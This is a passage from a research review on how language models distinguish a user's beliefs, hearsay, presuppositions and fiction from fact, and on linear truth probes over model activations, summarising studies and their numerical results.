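Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, tested ten open models on the first-person task with 18 expressions. Averaged over the models, accuracy was higher on true claims than on false ones by 28 percentage points for "I believe", 50 for "I vaguely remember" and 49 for "I am certain". For "I seriously doubt", it was 14 points lower on true claims.

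The gap is almost the same whether the user expresses a vague memory or certainty, so its size doesn't simply follow how sure the user sounds. Nguyen and Salim also used phrases ranging from "I am 0% confident" to "I am 100% confident". At stated confidence levels up to 80%, the five largest models scored at least 73% on both true and false claims. At 100%, their accuracy dropped by 18 to 48 points on false claims but hardly changed on true ones.

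Nguyen and Salim think that models often answer whether X is true instead of the question they were asked. This would explain why the gap reverses. A model that checks X will wrongly answer no to "Do I believe that X?" when X is false, and to "Do I seriously doubt that X?" when X is true, because the doubt is then misplaced. In one case, the user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B pointed out in its written reasoning that the pope was Urban II and the rule was Muslim, and answered no.

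About 43% of the reasoning texts Nguyen and Salim sampled contained a fact-check of this kind. On false claims, responses with a fact-check were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for those without one. Hard questions might lead to both fact-checking and errors, so Nguyen and Salim also added a sentence to the prompt that either required or forbade fact-checking.

| What the user says about X | X true, no instruction | X false, no instruction | X false, fact-check required | X false, fact-check forbidden |
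|---|---|---|---|---|
| I believe / think / suppose / am certain (average) | 86% | 48% | 37% | 81% |
| I vaguely remember | 83% | 33% | 25% | 62% |
| I am 80% confident | 79% | 57% | 36% | 82% |
| I seriously doubt | 54% | 69% | 61% | 81% |

The models differed greatly, which the averages don't show. With "believe" and no added instruction, Llama 3.3 70B confirmed that the user held a false belief in 93% of cases, while Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B did so in only 33%. The Qwen model reached 96% when told not to check facts, so it could evidently report the user's belief but usually didn't without that instruction.

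The right answer on the test is always yes, so a model that agreed with everything would score 100%. Nguyen and Salim moved "yes" between options A, B and C, which rules out a preference for option A but not for agreeing. Forbidding fact-checks may in part just make models more agreeable. Questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?" would help settle this, but Nguyen and Salim leave them to later work.

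They did control for agreeableness in a smaller experiment, in which they weakened the model's attention to the claim while it wrote its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the user's beliefs rose from 74% to 82%, while accuracy on whether the claims were true fell by only a percentage point. Of the other nine models, one got worse and the rest showed little or no benefit.

### Hearsay

A model might acknowledge that a claim comes from somebody else and still reason as though it were established. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) measures how far a claim moves a model's estimate of something else. For example, if the ground is wet and passers-by are holding umbrellas, it has probably rained. News of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely, but perhaps the news should count for less if somebody merely said it.

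Jhang took 240 such situations from an existing dataset. Each came with a hypothesis, one sentence that supports it and one that counts against it. The model gave a probability for the hypothesis after reading one of these sentences, introduced either by "Here is something else you learned" or by "Someone said that". The measure is half the distance between the two resulting probabilities:

movement = (probability after supporting sentence − probability after opposing sentence) / 2

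The model's initial estimate cancels out. In 15 set-ups, each a model run in a particular way, learned information moved the estimates by an average of 16 to 29 points. Hearsay moved them less in 13 of the 15, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. The table gives the average change in probability for four models.

| Model | Supporting, learned | Supporting, hearsay | Opposing, learned | Opposing, hearsay | Movement lost to hearsay |
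|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +25.9 | +23.3 | −24.7 | −16.5 | 5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +25.4 | +24.0 | −18.6 | −13.9 | 3.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | +14.4 | +4.7 | −25.6 | −25.7 | 4.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +17.8 | +16.1 | −17.3 | −17.2 | 0.9 |

In the 13 set-ups where hearsay counted for less, it lost between about a tenth and slightly more than a third of its effect. The discount was not uniform. Hearsay supporting a hypothesis had almost no effect on OLMo-2-7B, while hearsay against it had full effect, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol mainly discounted hearsay against the hypothesis. Hearsay also made estimates move in the wrong direction more often. For GPT-6.1 Sol, this happened in 11.7% of cases instead of 9.2%. These results do not fit a model that simply tags a claim as "somebody's word" and reduces its weight accordingly.

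It is unclear whether the discount is too small, because nobody has collected human answers to compare it with. People usually believe a stranger who mentions a festival, and "someone said" gives no reason for distrust. Shih and colleagues' phrase "unverified rumor" does give a reason, which may be why it had such a large effect on whether models followed the prompt. The answers behind Jhang's averages were also very noisy. When asked the same question twice, the locally run Qwen3-8B gave answers that differed by 9.6 points on average.

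### Moore's paradox

Moore's sentence, "It is raining, but I don't believe it", is absurd to assert even when it is true. By asserting the first half, the speaker presents herself as believing it, and the second half denies that she does. The absurdity comes from the first half's force (the fact that it is asserted) and not from its content, so it should disappear when the speaker isn't asserting anything. The sentence is therefore a good test of whether a model responds to force.

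Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, told eleven open models and Claude Haiku 5.5 that a woman called Robin had sincerely said something like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and asked whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted such sentences less often than "The side gate is closed, but that's okay" and more often than the contradiction "The side gate is closed, but it isn't". People rank the three kinds of sentence in the same order. Rewording the second half, or inserting a remark about another gate, generally did not make the models more willing to accept the sentence, so they had not merely memorised a string of words.

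The researchers then kept the sentence and changed what Robin was doing. A teacher asks her to read a line from her worksheet, "The side gate is closed", and add a comment. Robin says "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". Acceptance of this sentence rose by an average of 53 points in models that reasoned in writing first and 40 points in models that answered at once. In the same classroom, acceptance of "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which is not on the worksheet, fell by 4 points in the first group and rose by 10 in the second, so the setting did not make every odd sentence acceptable. The models responded to whether Robin was reading the first half or asserting it, although the words were the same.

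In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues looked for the reasoning behind these judgements. They asked the models why Robin might say various things and condensed the replies into twelve situations, which differ in what is true, what evidence she has, what she believes and what she is doing. In nine of them she makes an assertion. In the other three she

- reads aloud notes that say p, although she has looked and believes the opposite;
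- teases a worried friend by pretending to doubt p, which she knows to be true;
- misspeaks, because she is exhausted and meant to say another sentence.

For each situation, the models rated how likely Robin was to say each of four things: "p", "not p", "I don't know whether p" and "p, but I don't believe that". They also did the reverse, rating how likely each situation was once Robin had said one of the four. The two sets of ratings should fit together by Bayes' rule:

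P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation)

A listener who hears Robin say a sentence should rule out any situation in which Robin would never say it. The table shows results for five of the twelve situations from one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with reasoning on. The last column gives the model's rating of each situation given Moore's sentence, as a share of the total for all twelve.

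| Situation | "p" | "not p" | "I don't know" | Moore's sentence | Share after hearing Moore's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads aloud | 13% | 70% | 7% | 10% | 6% |
| Teases | 12% | 9% | 69% | 10% | 16% |
| Misspeaks | 92% | 1% | 6% | 1% | 6% |
| Has evidence for p, but a feeling makes her believe not p | 5% | 64% | 23% | 8% | 18% |
| Has no evidence and no opinion | 6% | 2% | 89% | 3% | 4% |

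The model's response to teasing is sensible, since "I don't know" is a good way to feign doubt. But when Robin has to read out notes that say p, the model assigns most of the probability to her announcing her own opinion instead. Given Moore's sentence, it assigns reading aloud a probability below the 8% that an even split over twelve situations would produce. At least this model, one of the smallest tested, defaults to treating Robin's words as assertions.

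The fourth situation in the table shows a mismatch that also occurs in larger models. In Zheng and colleagues' example, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't bring herself to trust it. Most of the models predicted that she would say it is not safe, as if people assert only what they believe, and ruled out "It's safe, but I don't believe it is". Yet when they were given that sentence, they offered this situation as an explanation. With reasoning switched on, such mismatches affected 27% to 58% of the situations that the models had ruled out for a speaker, depending on the model family, compared with 2% to 34% without it.

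The misspeaking case produced the opposite mismatch. Two models predicted that an exhausted Robin would say Moore's sentence by accident, but then answered that it made no sense. This seems less of a fault, since a slip of the tongue can be easy to explain and still make no sense.

In 70% of the reasoning texts for the sentence without context, the models rejected it by citing a rule, such as Moore's paradox itself or the principle that sincere assertion implies belief. When Robin was reading notes, they mostly reinterpreted the first half as a report of what the notes said, and never worked out what Robin could assert from her evidence and beliefs. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. The classroom result limits this conclusion, because whatever the models learned also covers when the sentence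 stops being odd. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what a model computes.

### Claims that a question takes for granted

Someone who asks "Why do people use only 10% of their brains?" takes it for granted that they do, without asserting it. Linguists call such content a presupposition. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 true, false and mixed claims into queries with five strengths of presupposition. The weakest is a neutral question, the second hints at a belief in the claim, and the third assumes that there is evidence for it. The fourth asks for an article supporting the claim, and the fifth demands one with citations.

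Six models from 2025, with reasoning switched on, failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, and 37% to 70% with the strongest wording. Reasoning improved overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 points.

Here, models went along with false claims that needed correcting, whereas on KaBLE they contradicted users who had only asked about their own beliefs. The studies used different models, so this contrast may not hold within any single model, but it suggests that models are more likely to dispute a claim when the question draws attention to it.

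A model may also support a false claim without accepting it, just as a person can write a one-sided article on request without believing it. Sathyanathan and colleagues scored only whether the response agreed with the claim, so their results for the two strongest wordings don't separate acceptance from obedience. The researchers read 240 responses in which two of the models had supported false claims. In 57% of them, the model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning, so in many of these cases it may have been complying with the user without accepting the claim.

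### "Thinks" and "looks for"

Verbs also signal whether a claim is true. "John knows the book is in the box" presupposes that the book is there, and linguists call verbs like "know" factive. "John thinks the book is in the box" leaves open whether the book is there, or even suggests that it isn't.

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of "thinks" in 41 open models, but they did not test a factive verb for comparison. In their stories, a character such as John puts a book in a box, and someone moves it to a basket, with or without John watching. The last sentence is either "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities of "box" and "basket" as the next word. Every story mentions both places twice, so a model can't succeed just by favoring the place mentioned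 more often.

Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether John had watched. The best model got 74.5% of the stories right, compared with about 83% for people. Larger models did better, and Steele and colleagues compare this with a similar effect of size in their own experiments.

"Thinks" made both models and people more likely to choose the box, where the book no longer was. The effect in people was in the middle of the range for models. Whether John had seen the book moved affected people's choices far more than any model's. Trott and colleagues suggest that models can learn the association from text, because writers often use "thinks" for doubtful or false claims. If John did not see the move, "box" is the right answer, so a model can appear to track his belief when it is partly reacting to the verb.

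### Data that the model knows to be false

None of these tests involves supposing something for the sake of argument. Even "I suppose that X", one of the expressions Nguyen and Salim added, conveys a hesitant belief. A task closer to supposition is writing up data without claiming that they are true. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models data about Czech and Slovak topics to turn into sentences. Some items were true. In others, the researchers had replaced a name, place or date with a different real one or an invented one.

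The falsehoods made almost no difference to how faithfully the sentences reproduced the data. Another model, Kimi K3, rated faithfulness from 1 to 5, and its ratings averaged 4.49 for true data, 4.46 for data with invented names and 4.44 for data with swapped names. Even that small difference may come from the rater, because Kimi's ratings were higher than human annotators' by 0.35 points on true data but by only 0.16 on swapped data. A second rater, DeepSeek V4 Pro, found a difference more than three times as large, but its ratings agreed less well with the annotators'.

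The large models copied data they had classified as swapped about as faithfully (4.92) as data they had classified as true (4.94), so a failure to notice false data doesn't seem to fully explain why they copied it. The models were poor at noticing it, though. Even the best could tell true, swapped and invented data apart only 54% of the time, where guessing would give about 33%.

Llama 4 Scout sometimes followed its memory instead of the data it was given. When the data dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, it wrote the correct year, 1620, despite instructions to preserve every value. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because he had not been born yet. The many answers that did follow the data are harder to interpret, because a model can restate a sentence without tracking whether it is true or who claims it.

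### Why the answers do not settle the mechanism

In one response to KaBLE, Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct answer for the wrong reason. The user was confident of a false claim, and the model answered yes, which counts as correct. But its reasoning treated the question as whether the claim was true, and described the claim as "already given as true". The model had accepted the false claim instead of reporting the user's confidence. If it had checked the claim and found it false, it would have answered no and been marked wrong.

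A wrong answer is equally ambiguous. One expert who commented on KaBLE for Science Media Centre Spain called the failure a premature fact check, and said that a system should first register what the speaker believes and only then verify it. The models that failed may have registered the belief but stated the facts instead because they tend to correct users. In Steele and colleagues' terms, the value slot would hold the right content while the router selected the wrong frame. A model that never stored the belief separately could give the same answer. Researchers could tell the two cases apart by redirecting the router at the end of the question. This should bring out the belief if the model stored it; otherwise, the router would have nothing to select.

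## Truth probes on single statements: true, false, fictional and unknown

A model's answers do not reveal what it has stored, so some researchers try to read truth from its activations. Most of their experiments use bare sentences such as "Paris is in France", with no speaker, story or supposition around them. These experiments cannot show whether a model marks content as true or merely entertained, but they do show what a truth probe responds to, and any test of supposed or fictional content with such a probe depends on that.

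### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, an early method that needed no labelled examples. It was designed to find knowledge in a model even when people cannot check the answers. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and one trained to get high ratings from people may make errors that the raters miss. Instead of labels, the method uses the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be right answers to a clear question.

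Burns and colleagues write out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the model's activation for each version. The two versions differ in their last word as well as in truth. To remove the effect of the word, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". They then fit a linear probe that gives the first version a probability p⁺ of being true and the second a probability p⁻, choosing the coefficients that minimise the average of

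loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe could make this term zero by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities towards 0. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". The loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas answering 0.5 twice would give a loss of 0.25. To get a single answer, the researchers average 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.85.

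Across five models and ten datasets, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models resisted, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The method's accuracy on UnifiedQA rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the activations still held right answers that the model no longer gave.

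The loss sorts statements into two groups without indicating which group is true, and Burns and colleagues scored whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. A more serious problem is that other properties besides truth also reverse between "yes" and "no". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) warns that the most prominent difference left after the subtraction may have nothing to do with knowledge. Anna's opinions, for example, would also satisfy the loss, because if she thinks cats are mammals, she rejects the claim that they are not. The method also leaves no room for statements without a truth value. Burns and colleagues describe the loss's second term as a version of the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false.

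### Mass-mean probes and the word "not"

Marks and Tegmark went back to labelled examples, but kept them very simple. Each of their main datasets repeats one sentence pattern, such as "The city of Paris is in France", "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and further sets add "not", "and" or "or". Their mass-mean probe is the simple method mentioned in the introduction, with μ⁺ and μ⁻ as the average activations of the true and false statements:

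θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,  p = sigmoid(θ·x)

An example with two-entry activations shows how the probe works and how it can fail. Suppose the average activation is (1, 1.5) for true sentences about cities and (−1, −1.5) for false ones. Then θ is (2, 3). If "Cairo is in Egypt" has the activation (0.9, 1.2), θ·x is 1.8 + 3.6 = 5.4, and p is above 0.99. The fourth column of the table gives this probe's results for other sentences.

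| Statement | True? | Activation | p, trained on plain sentences, θ = (2, 3) | p, trained on plain and negated sentences, θ = (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cairo is in Egypt | yes | (0.9, 1.2) | above 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Cairo is in Peru | no | (−1.1, −1.4) | below 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Cairo is not in Peru | yes | (1.1, −1.4) | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| Cairo is not in Egypt | no | (−1.0, 1.6) | 0.94 | 0.12 |

The probe classifies every plain sentence correctly and every negated one incorrectly. In this example, the second entry records whether the city and the country belong together, which Marks and Tegmark call "close association". This matches truth in plain sentences, but adding "not" reverses the match. If the training data also includes negated sentences, the second entry averages zero within the true statements and within the false ones. θ becomes (2, 0), and the probe classifies all four sentences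 correctly.

Real probes have failed in this way. The drop on negated sentences mentioned earlier comes from Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), which rebuilt a probe by Azaria and Mitchell, a small neural network, for LLaMA-30B. After training on topics such as animals, cities and companies, the probe scored 82.6% on scientific facts and 40.8% on negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the plain scientific facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised the score on negated facts only to 52.6%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probe had learned a feature that accompanies truth in the training data rather than truth itself. The 40.8% score supports this, because a probe that detected nothing relevant in the negated sentences would be right about half the time.

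In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained the failure in *Truth is Universal* with two directions, like the two entries in the example. A general direction separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain "not". A polarity-sensitive direction also separates them, but true and false swap sides when the sentence is negated. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns a mixture of both directions. The researchers found this pattern in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B, and a classifier that accounts for both directions sorted simple statements with 94% accuracy. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether the general direction might itself combine several narrower features. The reply was that it might, but that the direction carried over to new topics and kinds of sentence, and even to sentences that end in an exclamation mark.

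Probes that classify equally well can differ in how much their directions affect the model. Marks and Tegmark took directions learned from city sentences and their negations, added them to LLaMA-2-13B's activations on false Spanish translations, and asked the model whether the translations were true. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats false translations like true ones, the mass-mean direction scored 0.85. Directions from logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, and from contrast-consistent search scored 0.33 and 0.31. Marks and Tegmark explain that logistic regression finds the boundary that best separates the examples. If another feature's direction overlaps with the truth direction, this boundary tilts to reduce that feature's influence, and the probe's direction no longer matches the one the model uses.

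### How far a truth direction carries over

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that probes failed on negated sentences because of the models rather than the probes. They trained probes on affirmative sentences in eight Llama models and tested them on negated sentences about the same six topics. They scored how well each probe ranked true statements above false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 0 means every false statement ranked above every true one. Probes beat chance on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Beating chance is a low bar, since a score barely above 0.5 counts, but the results clearly improve with model size.

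In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single statements also worked on pairs joined by "and", but less well on pairs joined by "or". The probes also carried over to exam and trivia questions, though less strongly than to logical variations. To check that the probes were not creating the pattern, Bao and colleagues replaced the model's weights with random numbers, and the scores fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

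The result can also depend on which layer researchers probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on plain city sentences were nearly perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 they scored close to 0 on negated ones, reversing true and false. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

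Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the truth-related variation each of Bürger's two directions explained. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 0.38 of it and the general one about 0.1. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, both explained about 0.33, and in later layers the general direction explained more. The two directions therefore seem to reflect a stage of processing in which the model combines the association between city and country with the word "not". Bao and colleagues probed models of this size at layers 12 and 13, which may partly explain why their probes failed on two topics.

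Truth is harder to detect in claims that take several steps to check, such as Poulis and colleagues' example "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". For such claims, and for sums such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", probes could detect truth only in later layers, and the directions varied more from layer to layer. When the list contained only two cities, the results resembled those for simple facts, presumably because the model can check each city without counting. Telling the model to judge whether a statement is correct also changed the direction that the probe learned. A model may therefore not fully work out whether a complicated claim is true when it processes the claim without being asked to judge it.

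A probe might also succeed without detecting any judgement by the model if the wording alone predicts whether a statement is true. For example, a number comparison that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" will nearly always be true. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested how well wording alone predicts truth by training classifiers on short sequences of letters and words from Marks and Tegmark's statements, with no access to a model. Within a single dataset, most of these classifiers performed near chance, but on the two sets of number comparisons they reached 0.97 to 0.99. High probe accuracy on those two sets is therefore weak evidence that the probe detects a judgement by the model.

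Tests across datasets are more informative, because words that predict truth in one set do not help in another. When Garg trained the wording classifier on number comparisons and tested it on Spanish translations, its accuracy was 0.49. Marks and Tegmark's probes reached 0.97 on the same test. As a share of the possible improvement over the wording classifier, that is

(0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94

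The result was similar when both methods were trained on city sentences and their negations and then tested on negated translations. The wording classifier scored 0.50 and the probes scored 0.96 to 0.99. A better analysis of the text might score higher than Garg's, but it would need to find something in the wording of "larger than" sentences that helps determine whether "carne" means "meat".

### Unknown statements and a third answer

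All these probes must call every statement true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that a model may have no view on a statement. People can look up Bissau and label "Bissau is in Congo" false, but a model that never read about Bissau has no basis for either answer. They therefore call a statement true for a model if what the model learned in training sufficiently supports it, false if it sufficiently supports the negation, and "neither" if it sufficiently supports neither one.

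Their method trains one probe to pick out true statements, another for false ones and another for "neither". Instead of always reading the last token, each probe first learns which tokens carry the signal. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", for instance, the signal cannot appear before "Latvia", because until then the sentence could still turn out either way. A final formula converts the scores of the three probes, z, into probabilities:

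p(label) = exp(z for that label) / sum of exp(z) over all three labels

Scores of 0.5 for true, −0.3 for false and 2.0 for neither give "neither" a probability of 0.76, though the actual method first rescales each score. The researchers also calibrate the probe so that its output includes the right label at a chosen rate. When the scores don't clearly favor one label, the probe can return more than one, such as "true or neither".

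To create statements that were neither true nor false, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented cities, drugs, diseases and words, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" and "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia". In 16 models, they found a signal for such statements that was distinct from the signals for true and false ones. The signals for truth and falsehood were also not exact opposites. Common probes that classify statements only as true or false confidently gave many of the invented statements one of those labels, and in some settings did worse than asking the model.

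However, the third signal may not mean "no truth value". Every statement in this class contains a made-up name, so the probe may be detecting unfamiliar words. Even if it does detect missing knowledge, that is different from detecting whether a speaker asserts a claim. A traveller can sincerely assert that Staakess is in Marbate, and a teacher can say "Suppose Paris is in Egypt" to pupils who know that it is not. A probe that worked as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad intend should label the statement about Staakess "neither" and the one about Paris "false", although only the traveller is asserting anything.

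### Familiar fiction and unfamiliar inventions

Fiction helps to separate unfamiliar names from missing truth values, because a fictional place like Bikini Bottom does not exist but appears in models' training data. Dies and colleagues collected statements about fiction, including "Snozzberry is a type of berry", and classed them as "neither" true nor false, even when they are true in their stories. They estimated how familiar each group of statements was from the models' probabilities for the final words. True statements about the world were the most familiar, followed by false ones, then fiction, then newly invented claims.

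A preamble of invented claims can make models stop accepting true statements. For cities, the median share of true statements no longer accepted was 51% to 53% after invented claims, 27% after claims from fiction, and 17% after claims from fiction that were all true in their stories. For word definitions, the shares were 49% to 67% after invented claims and 29% to 34% after claims from fiction. The contrast was weaker for medical claims. Dies and colleagues matched the letter patterns of one group of inventions to those of fiction, so odd spelling alone probably doesn't explain the difference. But a familiar fictional place like Bikini Bottom could disrupt a model less than an invented one like Norminsk, even if the model represents neither as made up.

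In the same study, the researchers also retrained Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe with either fictional or invented statements labelled as true, and counted how many true statements it then rejected. The median share rejected was below 2% for cities, 4% for medical claims and 8% for word definitions, with no consistent difference between fiction and invention. Dies and colleagues see the two sets of results as broadly in line, but the experiments measure different things, because a preamble changes the model's activations, whereas relabelling changes only the probe. The low percentages show that a probe can learn to accept fictional or invented statements without rejecting many true ones, but not that the model's own judgements are stable.

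Fictional truth may also lie along a different direction from factual truth. According to Poulis and colleagues, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that whether a probe carries over depends on whether the truth is empirical, logical or fictional. Activations carry information about which things are real. For example, *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) uses the difference between the small model Phi-2's activations on matched prompts to read what it retrieves for real and fictional entities.

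### Whether probes only measure plausibility

Marks and Tegmark found that a statement's truth correlates with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to its text at 0.85 for city sentences and 0.95 for translations, but at −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions. A probe that only tracked probability would therefore do well on plain statements and badly on negated ones. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did fail where the correlation was negative, while truth probes trained on both plain and negated sentences worked on both.

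When the researchers pushed LLaMA-2-13B along the mass-mean direction for likely text, false translations moved 0.70 of the way towards being labelled true, compared with 0.85 for a truth direction. This result is harder to explain, because the probe with the likely-text direction was poor at telling true statements from false ones in general. The close match between truth and probability among translations may account for it. Either way, a direction can change whether a model labels a statement true without representing truth.

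Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, studied plausibility in its own right. They distinguish four kinds of event:

- chilling a drink with ice, which is probable
- chilling it with snow, which is improbable
- chilling it with fire, which is impossible
- chilling it with yesterday, which is inconceivable, because the words do not describe anything that could be tried

For each pair of categories, the researchers took matched sentences, subtracted one sentence's activation at the full stop from the other's, and averaged the differences to get a vector. They then tested these vectors on sentences from other studies. One test pair was "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" and the same sentence with "traveler", where the nonsensical version contains the more closely related words. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors distinguished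 the categories at least as well as sentence probability did. Smaller models did worse, and probability was better at separating probable from inconceivable sentences. During training, the inconceivable category separated from the others first, and improbable events separated from impossible ones last.

Models therefore represent more about plausibility than we can learn from the probability they assign to a sentence. But plausibility differs from truth. Somebody may really have chilled a drink with snow, unusual as that is, and "Paris is in Italy" is false even though it describes a possible world. Testing plausibility vectors on the sentences used for truth vectors, and vice versa, would show how much the two overlap in a model. A probe that measures only plausibility should rate "Paris is in Italy" well above "Paris is in a teaspoon", while a truth probe should classify both as false.

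Familiarity is harder to rule out than plausibility. The tests with "not" rule out the simple version, that probes recognise sentences people often write, because hardly anybody writes "Cairo is not in Peru". They don't rule out the possibility raised earlier, that probes track common belief, because a model could work out what follows from a common belief as well as from a fact. Only statements that are widely believed but false could show whether probes track common belief or truth.

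### Jansma's objection from self-reference

Jansma (2026) argues in *Truth is not a direction* that no probe could capture truth completely, however good the model. The argument follows the logician Alfred Tarski, who showed that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for all of its own sentences. Jansma's example is "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE". If the probe outputs "false", the sentence describes the output correctly and is true, so the probe is wrong. If the probe outputs "true", the sentence is false, so the probe is wrong again.

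Jansma also tried this with a simple probe on Qwen3.5-4B. The probe was trained on 120 sentences and was 94% accurate on 36 others. Its scores for sentences of this type were scattered, although it classified "This sentence is written in English" correctly.

Allowing degrees of truth helps only in the simplest case. If "This sentence is not true" is true to degree x, it must also be true to degree 1 − x, so x is 0.5. But the problem returns with "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5", since any score below 0.5 makes it true and any other score makes it false. Adding a third output, "neither", would not help. If a probe outputs "neither" for "The probe does not label this sentence true", the sentence is true, but the probe has not labeled it true.

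The argument rules out a probe, linear or not, that is right about everything English can express, and it does not depend on anything about language models. It concerns only sentences that describe the probe's own verdict, so it leaves open whether a probe could be right about every ordinary statement of fact, such as "Cairo is in Egypt". People face the same limit, since nobody who must reply yes or no can correctly answer "Will you answer no to this question?", but they can still know ordinary facts.

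## Truth probes on statements that follow premises, denials and other speakers' claims

In most texts, a statement follows others that support it, contradict it or report what somebody thinks. After a description of children playing in water, a truth probe may rate "The children are wet" higher than the same sentence on its own. Tests on such sequences bear more directly on whether models distinguish asserted from entertained content, because researchers can keep a statement fixed and change whether the text affirms it, denies it or attributes it to someone.

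### Affirmed and denied premises

A model could treat a stated premise as true because the text affirms it, or it could rely instead on its own estimate of whether the premise is true. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of scores designed to distinguish these two possibilities.

Their prompts label every statement "correct" or "incorrect". One set uses school science questions, such as whether New York's shortest period of daylight falls in December or June. The prompt affirms or denies two premises, that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter, and then proposes an answer. The probe scores only this answer, called the hypothesis. The premises imply "December" and contradict "June". The other set describes pictures that the model cannot see. For example, if four children are playing in some water,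 it follows that they are wet.

The table gives average scores for Llama2-7b. The probe is a logistic regression trained on hypotheses without premises. The model's own answers come from the probabilities it gives to "correct" and "incorrect" as the next word.

| Hypothesis and measure | No premise | Premise affirmed | Premise denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, follows from premise: probe | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
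| Science, follows from premise: model's answer | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Science, contradicts premise: probe | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Science, contradicts premise: model's answer | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Picture, follows from premise: probe | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Picture, follows from premise: model's answer | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The premise effect, PE, is the change that an affirmed premise makes to the hypothesis's score:

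PE = p(affirmed premise) − p(no premise)

Four error scores express other changes as multiples of it:

- E1 = |p(premise of random letters) − p(no premise)| / |PE|
- E2 = |p(unrelated premise) − p(no premise)| / |PE|
- E3 = (p(denied premise) − p(no premise)) / PE, or 0 if this is negative
- E4 = |p(denied premise) − p(affirmed premise)| / |PE|

E1 and E2 should be close to 0 in any model, because nonsense and unrelated facts are irrelevant to the hypothesis. E3 should be 0 if the hypothesis's score follows the prompt's labels for the premises, since denying a supporting premise should lower the score or leave it unchanged. E4 should be 0 if the score depends on the model's own estimate of the premise, since New York is in the northern hemisphere whichever label the prompt attaches. A probe that responds to premises cannot score 0 on both E3 and E4.

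In the first row of the table, PE is 0.78 − 0.50 = 0.28. E3 is then 0.09/0.28 = 0.32, and E4 is 0.19/0.28 = 0.68. The denial cancels about two thirds of the premise effect, so the model mostly follows what the text says, but the denied premise still gives the hypothesis some support.

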